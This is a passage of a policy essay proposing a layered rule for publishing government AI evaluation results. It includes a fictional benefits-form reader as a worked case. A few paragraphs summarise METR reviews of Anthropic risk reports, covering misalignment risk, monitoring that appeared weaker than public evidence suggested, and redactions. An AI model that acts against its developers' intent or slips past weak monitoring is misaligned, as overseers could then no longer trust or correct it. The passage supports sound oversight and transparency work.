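Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined how well this works. They interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies, and analyzed 39 completed FactSheets. Two researchers separately scored the answers on a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, then settled their disagreements.

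Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 FactSheets got the top score for this. Only 18 reported any performance results. Most of the other 21 named a measure, such as accuracy, but gave no figure. One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which a city can't interpret without knowing what questions the vendor asked. None of the reported evaluations used publicly available test data, so a city couldn't compare two products by their scores.

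The interviews help explain these gaps. Vendors often treated the FactSheet as advertising, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Some public officials wanted evidence about safety and quality, but others cared mainly about whether the product would solve their problem. The coalition checks answers more for completeness than for accuracy, so each city has to judge the claims itself.

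The 39 FactSheets come from vendors that chose to take part, and other vendors may disclose more or less. The researchers worked closely with the coalition's leaders, which could have made them sympathetic to the project, though their findings are mostly critical. They concluded that FactSheets work better for starting a conversation between a city and a vendor than as an assessment.

A registry of buyers' test results would avoid much of this problem. If a city measured how often a permit-checking tool missed a violation, it could post the figure beside the vendor's FactSheet. The vendor would then find it harder to leave the performance question blank, and a smaller city without technical staff would have at least one figure that didn't come from the vendor.

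### What must accompany a result

A result holds only for the system version, settings and cases tested, so another agency should not rely on it without the details in this table.

| Detail | Why the other agency needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact version and test date | The vendor may have changed the model since |
| Instructions, filters and other settings | A model can fail without a safeguard and pass with it |
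| Source of the test cases and how testers chose them | Cases from one region or program may not resemble those from another |
| Number of cases and failures, overall and by group | The agency can estimate the rate for its own mix of cases |
| Definition of a failure | Agencies may count partial errors differently |
| Who ran the test | A vendor that ran it may have chosen easier conditions |
| What the testers did not measure | The agency knows what it still has to test |
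| A contact, and a promise to send corrections | The agency can learn when the result is out of date |

Results by group are especially useful to another buyer. Suppose one agency finds that a system misreads 4% of typed forms and 20% of handwritten ones. If only a tenth of its forms are handwritten, its overall error rate is 5.6%. At a second agency, where half the forms are handwritten, the same system would misread about 12%. If the second agency received only the first agency's overall rate, it would underestimate its own errors by more than half.

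That estimate assumes that handwriting and scan quality are similar at both agencies. The second agency can check this with a small test on 100 of its own forms. If the estimate is right, the agency will usually find between 6 and 18 errors. If it finds 25, something about its forms or settings is different, and it needs to run a full test before it can use the system.

Reports of failures are usually easier for other agencies to reuse than reports of passes. When one agency finds that a system confuses types of dwelling, every other buyer has a reason to check for the same fault, even in a different region. A pass in one region is much weaker evidence of how the system will perform in another. Agencies should therefore use each other's failure reports to decide what to test, and be cautious about skipping a test because the system passed it elsewhere.

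Every shared test result needs to expire, either on a set date or after a specified event. When a vendor reports a change under GSA's AI clause, GSA could forward the report to every agency that has relied on a test of that model.

### Whether closed sharing could replace publication

Some officials may prefer to share results only within government. An agency can then give other agencies the full report, including a vendor's confidential explanation of a fault and the steps that reproduce it, without exposing these details to attackers or the vendor's competitors. It can also name products that tested badly without starting a public dispute, and send a warning the same day instead of waiting for lawyers to redact it.

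People may also be more candid in private. The FactSheet study gives some support for this, because vendors that knew the public could read their answers often wrote advertisements. One city privacy specialist described a vendor that answered as well as it could because it trusted the city not to use an imperfect answer against it. But this evidence is about what vendors choose to report about themselves, and an agency that measured an error rate doesn't depend on the vendor's candor in the same way.

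The officials GAO interviewed for its review were not systematically recording lessons even for their own colleagues, and they blamed the lack of a requirement. This also casts doubt on the idea that publicity stops agencies from sharing. The officials might have been reluctant to tell an auditor that they feared embarrassment, but a promise of secrecy alone probably wouldn't have made them record the lessons.

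Mistakes last longer when agencies share test results only with each other. When Essex Police relied on a test of face recognition software from a company other than its supplier, a campaign group noticed the mistake because it could read both the force's assessment and the original test. If federal agencies made the same mistake with a result in a closed repository, only other officials could catch it. People whose cases a system affects also couldn't see its error rate.

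In Nextgov/FCW's *GSA aims to publish results on USAi program, official says* (2026), Whitman said that "we owe the public some transparency" about whether USAi, GSA's shared platform, is successful, and that GSA would release a report on the platform's first six months. He said GSA works with data on which agencies use the tools, what they use them for, how many people use them and how the tools affect the agencies' work. A report on those subjects would be welcome, but a city could not learn from it how often a model fails.

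Opening the federal channels to state and local governments would reduce the gap. For example, GSA could give their purchasing staff accounts on its repository. But the agency would have to check and manage thousands of organizations. A report that a city receives might also become subject to its state's public records law, so federal agencies would have to assume that anything they shared widely could become public.

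Private warnings are still the better way to pass on a working attack or a vendor's secrets to agencies that already use a product. But a county considering the same product next year may have no account, no contact at GSA and no reason to suspect a problem. Its staff can still find a public summary by searching for the product's name.

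## A disclosure rule for government AI evaluations

Agencies could publish most of what they learn from testing AI if they divided each evaluation into a public notice, a public summary, a restricted annex and a sealed record of exploits. The deadlines in the proposed rule below are starting points, and a trial might show that some are wrong.

Canada's industry department, ISED, already advises dividing results by audience. Its post *What information should AI evaluators share?* suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments and oversight offices, and for developers, who need to know about vulnerabilities to fix them. It recommends maximum transparency as the default. But ISED sets no deadlines and doesn't say who decides what to withhold, the two gaps an embarrassed agency is most likely to exploit.

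| Layer | Contents | Who can read it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public notice | The product, its use, the tester and what the test will measure | Everyone | Before the test starts, or when it ends if the testers need surprise |
| Public summary | Ten fixed fields | Everyone | By the day staff start using the system on real cases |
| Restricted annex | The full test report, including the vendor's confidential explanations | Agencies that use or may buy the product, inspectors general and GAO | The same day as the summary, with urgent warnings sent at once |
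| Sealed record | The exact steps that exploit a security flaw | The vendor, the agency's security staff and its inspector general | The day the testers confirm the flaw |

The rule would cover any evaluation that informs a decision to buy, start using, restrict or stop using a system, but not a programmer's quick checks while setting up a chatbot. For classified systems, the public summary might have to contain only a verdict, as in the Pentagon's weapons reports.

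### The ten fields of the public summary

The summary would list:

1. the system and its version
2. what the agency uses it for
3. who tested it
4. the method
5. the sample
6. the results, with their uncertainty
7. the results by group
8. known limits
9. the decision the agency took
10. what the agency withheld, and why.

Every field needs an answer, but "not measured" is allowed, so readers won't face the unexplained gaps they find in the FDA's device summaries.

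Most of the fields come from recent standards for reporting AI tests. ISED asks evaluators to report at least the purpose, method, model settings, limits and any conflicts of interest. An agency also has to report its decision, because it will use the system on people.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A developer's report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to three developers' reports to look for practical improvements. An inspector general could grade public summaries the same way. A summary that included only "We tested the system for accuracy" would get no points for results, and one that gave an error rate without the number of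 cases might get half a point.

According to *Audit Cards* (2025), AI audit reports often leave out context, especially what protected the audit's integrity. The tester field should therefore show who paid for the test, whether the vendor saw the test cases in advance, and whether the testers had more access than an ordinary customer.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes a draft that covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST invited procurement specialists to comment on the draft. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces a guide to the statistics, warns that people who report benchmark scores may confuse different kinds of performance or misstate the uncertainty. For example, a benefits agency might treat a system's accuracy on last year's test files as its exact accuracy on next year's applications.

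Neither document is a template for every kind of evaluation. NIST's draft is about automated benchmarks, and the best-practice guide from NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government AI testers for which ISED wrote its post, is about automated tests and excludes red-teaming. Agencies would have to write their own instructions for reporting red-teaming and operational tests, perhaps starting with the numbers of attempts and failures.

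The method field should describe the test questions without revealing all of them. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a new NIST program that tests models on data they have not seen, beginning with models that interpret images as well as text. Agencies can likewise keep their own test sets hidden from the models they evaluate.

### Deadlines, redactions and the vendor's reply

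An agency that tests a system already in use should publish the summary within 30 days of finishing the test. An agency that drops a purchase should publish within 30 days of that decision. Otherwise it could hide any bad result by canceling the contract, and the next buyer would have to discover the problem again, as could have happened with VA's suicide-prevention tool. An agency that has not decided whether to buy a system should publish 90 days after the test ends.

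Competitions need an exception because US law restricts what officials can disclose before an award. The notice would describe the type of product without naming the bidders, and the summary would be published after the award. The summary would name the winner and identify each losing product by a letter, unless its vendor agreed to be named.

The official who decides on redactions should not have chosen the product or negotiated with the vendor. This official could work in a testing office that reports to the head of the agency. For each redaction, the official would record one of five reasons: a vendor's secret, a security risk, personal data, test questions that the agency wants to reuse, or staff advice given before a decision. Security redactions would also need a review date.

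The vendor would get the draft summary 15 working days before publication. It would have 10 of those days to mark any secrets, explain why they qualify and write a comment of up to 300 words, which the agency would publish beside the results. If the vendor didn't reply, the agency would publish on schedule. The vendor could correct a wrong version number or dispute the method, but it couldn't veto the findings. It could still go to court to protect its confidential information. To strengthen the agency's legal position in such a case, Congress should pass a law authorizing publication.

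The agency would mark a summary as out of date within ten working days if:

- the vendor replaces the model or reports a material change to it
- the agency changes the settings or starts using the system for something else
- monitoring shows that performance has clearly worsened
- someone finds a mistake in the test
- the vendor repairs a flaw, or an embargo ends.

It would then correct the summary or test the system again. Older versions of the summary would stay online with the date and reason for each change, so that nobody could quietly erase an answer the way CBP did in its AI inventory.

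### A statement about the withheld part

When an agency withholds part of an evaluation, readers can't know whether the missing part would change their minds unless someone who has read the whole file tells them. Recent examples from an AI developer's reports about its own models show how useful such a statement is and where it falls short.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with redactions, argued that misalignment (a tendency to act against what people intend) in the company's models was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed the internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate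 for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also disclosed that examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The public needed to know that last point. Readers still can't see the examples, but they know to trust the monitoring less. If METR had said only that it agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, readers would have had too much confidence in one of the main safeguards.

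Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed this and said that Anthropic had redacted nothing, and that they had made only minor edits after its feedback and had not changed their conclusions. Readers cannot verify these statements. A reviewer who depends on a company for access also has a reason to soften any criticism. An inspector general who writes such a statement for a government evaluation should have a legal right to read the file and to publish the statement without the agency's permission.

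METR faced heavier redactions in its next project, which ended in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. To avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table showing which evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

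The public and private versions of Anthropic's report also differed on how much AI was speeding up research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a consultant's commentary (Brinsa, 2026), reports that the public version said AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor". The public wording was arguably accurate, but it sounded more certain than the private wording. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was low but said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

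According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that the redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". An agency can use a statement like this to warn readers that something important is missing, but they still can't check the evidence. Agencies should therefore publish every number they safely can and use such statements only for the numbers they withhold.

The statement can be short. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, begins with one sentence stating that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. When readers asked about METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions: details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He said none had affected the conclusions.

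For a government evaluation, the inspector general should confirm that they have read the whole file, then state whether the withheld part would change any entry in the public summary and whether it makes the system look better or worse. To do this, the inspector general needs both the full file and the draft summary. METR had both redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

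### A worked case

Suppose a benefits agency buys FormReader, a fictional system that copies details such as income from applicants' documents. In the agency's tests, FormReader misreads 80 of 2,000 files drawn at random from last year's applications, including 36 of the 400 handwritten files. The testers also find a security flaw, which the vendor has not fixed by the time the agency wants to start using the system.

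The agency first has to work out how far its error rates might be off by chance. One common method, the Wilson interval, uses the observed error rate *p*, the number of files *n*, and *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For the handwritten files, *p* is 0.09 and *n* is 400. The formula becomes (0.0948 ± 0.0285) ÷ 1.0096, or 6.6% to 12.2%.

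| Files | Tested | Misread | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,000 | 80 | 4.0% | 3.2% to 5.0% |
| Handwritten | 400 | 36 | 9.0% | 6.6% to 12.2% |
| Typed | 1,600 | 44 | 2.8% | 2.1% to 3.7% |

The difference in error rates between handwritten and typed files is far too large to be due to chance. If the agency published only the overall rate of 4.0%, people with handwritten forms would greatly underestimate how likely an error is.

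The formula assumes that the files are independent. If many of the handwritten files came from a few clinics that use the same confusing form, 400 files might contain only as much information as 200 independent ones. The interval would then be about 1.4 times as wide.

The test runs from March 1 to April 30. The agency posts the notice in February and reports the flaw to the vendor on April 13. It sends the draft summary to the vendor in early May and publishes the final version on June 1, the day staff start using the system.

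| Field | Entry in the public summary |
|---|---|
| System and version | FormReader 4.1, with the agency's settings of March 1 |
| Use | Copies income and household details from applicants' documents for caseworkers, who make the decisions |
| Tester | The agency's testing office, which did not choose the product. The vendor did not see the test files |
| Method | Two clerks agreed on the correct details for each file. A file counts as misread if any detail that matters to the decision is wrong |
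| Sample | 2,000 files drawn at random from last year's applications |
| Results | 80 misread: 4.0% (3.2% to 5.0%) |
| Results by group | Handwritten: 9.0% (6.6% to 12.2%), 36 of 400. Typed: 2.8% (2.1% to 3.7%), 44 of 1,600. By language: not measured |
| Known limits | The test included no photos taken with phones. Staff's own error rate on the same files: not measured |
| Decision | Use for typed files only. Staff read handwritten files, and a second person checks every approval until the vendor repairs a security flaw |
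| Withheld, and why | Details of the flaw, until July 12 at the latest (security). The vendor's explanation of the handwriting errors (vendor's secret). The test files (personal data) |

The vendor's comment would appear below the table, followed by the inspector general's statement. In this case, the inspector general would write that the withheld flaw makes the system easier to deceive than readers would infer from the error rates, but that none of the withheld information changes those rates.

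The results by group affected the agency's decision as well as its summary. Keeping handwritten files out of the system lowers the expected error rate from 4.0% to about 2.8%. If the agency receives 80,000 typed applications a year, it should still expect the system to misread about 2,200 of them (between 1,600 and 2,900), so applicants need an easy way to have a person check the details.

| Reader | What they receive | How they can use it |
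|---|---|---|
| An applicant with a typed form | The public summary, through a link in the decision letter | To ask for a person to check what the system read |
| A reporter or legislator | The notice, the summary and the inspector general's statement | To ask why the agency started before the repair and didn't measure errors by language |
| Another agency | The annex as well, with error rates for each type of form and, by May 28, the type of flaw and the workaround | To estimate its own error rate and protect its own system |
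| The vendor | The draft summary, the exact steps that exploit the flaw, and some misread files without personal details | To repair the system or dispute the result |
| The inspector general | Everything | To check the summary against the full file |
| A competitor or a fraudster | Only what the public can read | To learn that the system is weak on handwriting and has a flaw of some kind |

If half of the other agency's files are handwritten, that agency should expect an error rate of about 5.9%, well above the overall 4.0%. The annex would also show that the attack worked in 9 of 60 attempts (15%, with an interval of 8% to 26%), so the agency would know to have its staff check approvals too.

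The sealed record would follow the 90-day timetable for security flaws, so by July 12 the agency would publish its findings on the flaw without the exact steps.

Suppose the agency had instead decided in May that the system wasn't worth the trouble and canceled the contract. It would still publish the summary within 30 days, with "Canceled" as its decision. The vendor would probably be angrier, having also lost the sale. But other agencies may still be considering the product, and they would benefit from the test even though this agency no longer needs it.

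Suppose instead that the agency keeps the system and checks 500 typed files in September. It finds that the system misread 30 of them, or 6.0%, with an interval of 4.2% to 8.4%. The whole interval is above the published one of 2.1% to 3.7%, so the agency should immediately mark the summary as out of date and look for the cause. An agency that waits until the intervals no longer overlap will miss some smaller but real declines in accuracy, so caseworkers should be able to trigger a review earlier.

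### Rival rules

The great advantage of full publication is that no official decides what to hide. Outsiders could check every label and might find that the clerks had marked some correct readings as errors. But the agency would have to release 2,000 people's benefit files and give fraudsters a working attack. The vendor could also train its next version on the test. ISED suggests describing how evaluators made and checked a sensitive dataset, possibly with invented examples. A few invented forms would let outsiders check much of FormReader's test without exposing any applicants.

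Publication on request already exists in the United States under FOIA. It takes agencies little work because they prepare only the records people request. But an applicant would have to know that the agency had tested FormReader, request the results and hope to receive them before the appeal deadline. Requesters can also receive nothing, as Protect Democracy did when the government withheld all 60 pages about its review framework. FOIA would still be useful under the layered rule, because people could use the summary to decide which parts of the annex to request.

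A more serious alternative to public disclosure is to keep evaluations secret but give auditors access. An inspector general or the Government Accountability Office (GAO) could read every evaluation and tell the public only whether the agency had acted properly. Vendors and attackers would learn almost nothing, and testers could write freely.

The main difficulty is that the public would also have to trust the auditors' judgment. Cotra (2026) makes this argument in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, though about the risk that people lose control of advanced AI. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. She argues that if evaluators visited a company and published only a verdict, outsiders would struggle to tell whether they had investigated well. When evaluators explain their evidence and methods, outsiders can more easily recognize the competent ones, and companies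 find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. Outside scientists can also contribute, and they have less to gain than a company's employees from moving fast.

Cotra's argument probably applies even more strongly to FormReader. Assessing the risk from an advanced AI model takes difficult scientific judgment, which is a reason to rely on experts, but anyone can understand that a system misread 36 of 400 handwritten files. An auditor might have good reasons for certifying FormReader as acceptable because it read 96% of files correctly, but applicants with handwritten forms would have had no chance to disagree.

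Cotra accepts that limited staff and companies' intellectual property make complete transparency impossible. Some of an agency's file will always have to stay private, and an auditor should check that part.

### Objections to the rule

Some vendors might refuse to bid if results are disclosed, though the hearing aid and face recognition tests suggest that this fear is often exaggerated. Listing the ten fields in the request for bids would help, because every vendor would face the same terms. The risk is greater when only one or two companies can supply a product, or when a vendor offers it for almost nothing and has little revenue to lose. In such cases the agency could agree to leave out a particular detail, as long as it notes the omission in the summary.

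Testers may soften findings that will be published, but they can do this much more easily with descriptions than with counts, such as 36 errors in 400 files. Posting the test plan beforehand also makes it harder for them to drop a measure that gives awkward results.

Agencies should also show what changed after the vendor commented. When Anthropic revised a risk report in early 2026, METR (2026) published separate reviews of the two versions and an appendix on how the reviews differed. Agencies could keep a similar record in the annex. Some softening would still happen, so the annex should include the testers' own frank interpretation, where at least other agencies and auditors can read it.

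The most serious objection may be that agencies might test less. OMB requires tests for high-impact uses, but many other evaluations are voluntary, and an official who fears bad publicity can skip them. Agencies might also relabel real evaluations as informal checks to escape the rule.

The AI inventory could help by showing "not tested" beside every system without an evaluation, which would make avoiding tests embarrassing too. Inspectors general could also review a sample of the informal checks. Neither remedy would make up for a useful experiment that a cautious manager decided not to start, so the rule might exempt small exploratory tests until an agency relies on one to make a decision.

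Some people will misread the numbers, but publishing uncertainty intervals should help. ISED gives the example of two models that answer 83 and 87 of 100 questions correctly. The interval for the first runs from 74% to 89%, and it overlaps so much with the interval for the second that the difference could easily be chance.

A more likely mistake is to judge FormReader without a comparison. A 4.0% error rate sounds bad, but if clerks misread 6% of the same files, the system would be an improvement. The agency admitted in its summary that it hadn't measured the clerks' error rate, and it should do so in its next test. When a number could mislead readers, agencies should usually add the missing figure.

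Disclosure will raise the cost of evaluations. Suppose a summary, an annex and the inspector general's review together take ten working days at $800 a day. Each evaluation would then cost an extra $8,000, and covering all 445 high-impact uses once would cost about $3.6 million. These costs are invented, and disputes with vendors could raise them. But $8,000 would add only 4% to the cost of a $200,000 test, and another agency that reused the result could save far more than that.

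$8,000 would be too much for a small test. ISED recommends making disclosure proportionate to a system's risk and possible effects. An agency trying out a meeting-summary tool could fill in the ten fields on half a page and skip the annex.

### How to test the rule

OMB could recruit 20 agencies and choose ten at random to follow the rule immediately. The other ten would start a year later. During that year, OMB would compare how many evaluations each group ran, how many vendors bid for its contracts and how long purchases took. All 20 agencies should keep private records of their evaluations from the beginning. Otherwise the first group might appear to run more evaluations only because it had to publish them.

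OMB should also check whether people understand the summaries. It could give the FormReader summary to a few hundred applicants, caseworkers and purchasing officials, and ask how often the system misreads handwritten forms and what remains secret. If many applicants answered 4% to the first question, the agency should move the results for each group to the top of the summary.

If the first group ran far fewer tests or lost many bidders, OMB should narrow the rule before extending it to other agencies. The trial would have only ten agencies in each group, so it could detect a large drop in testing but might well miss a small one.
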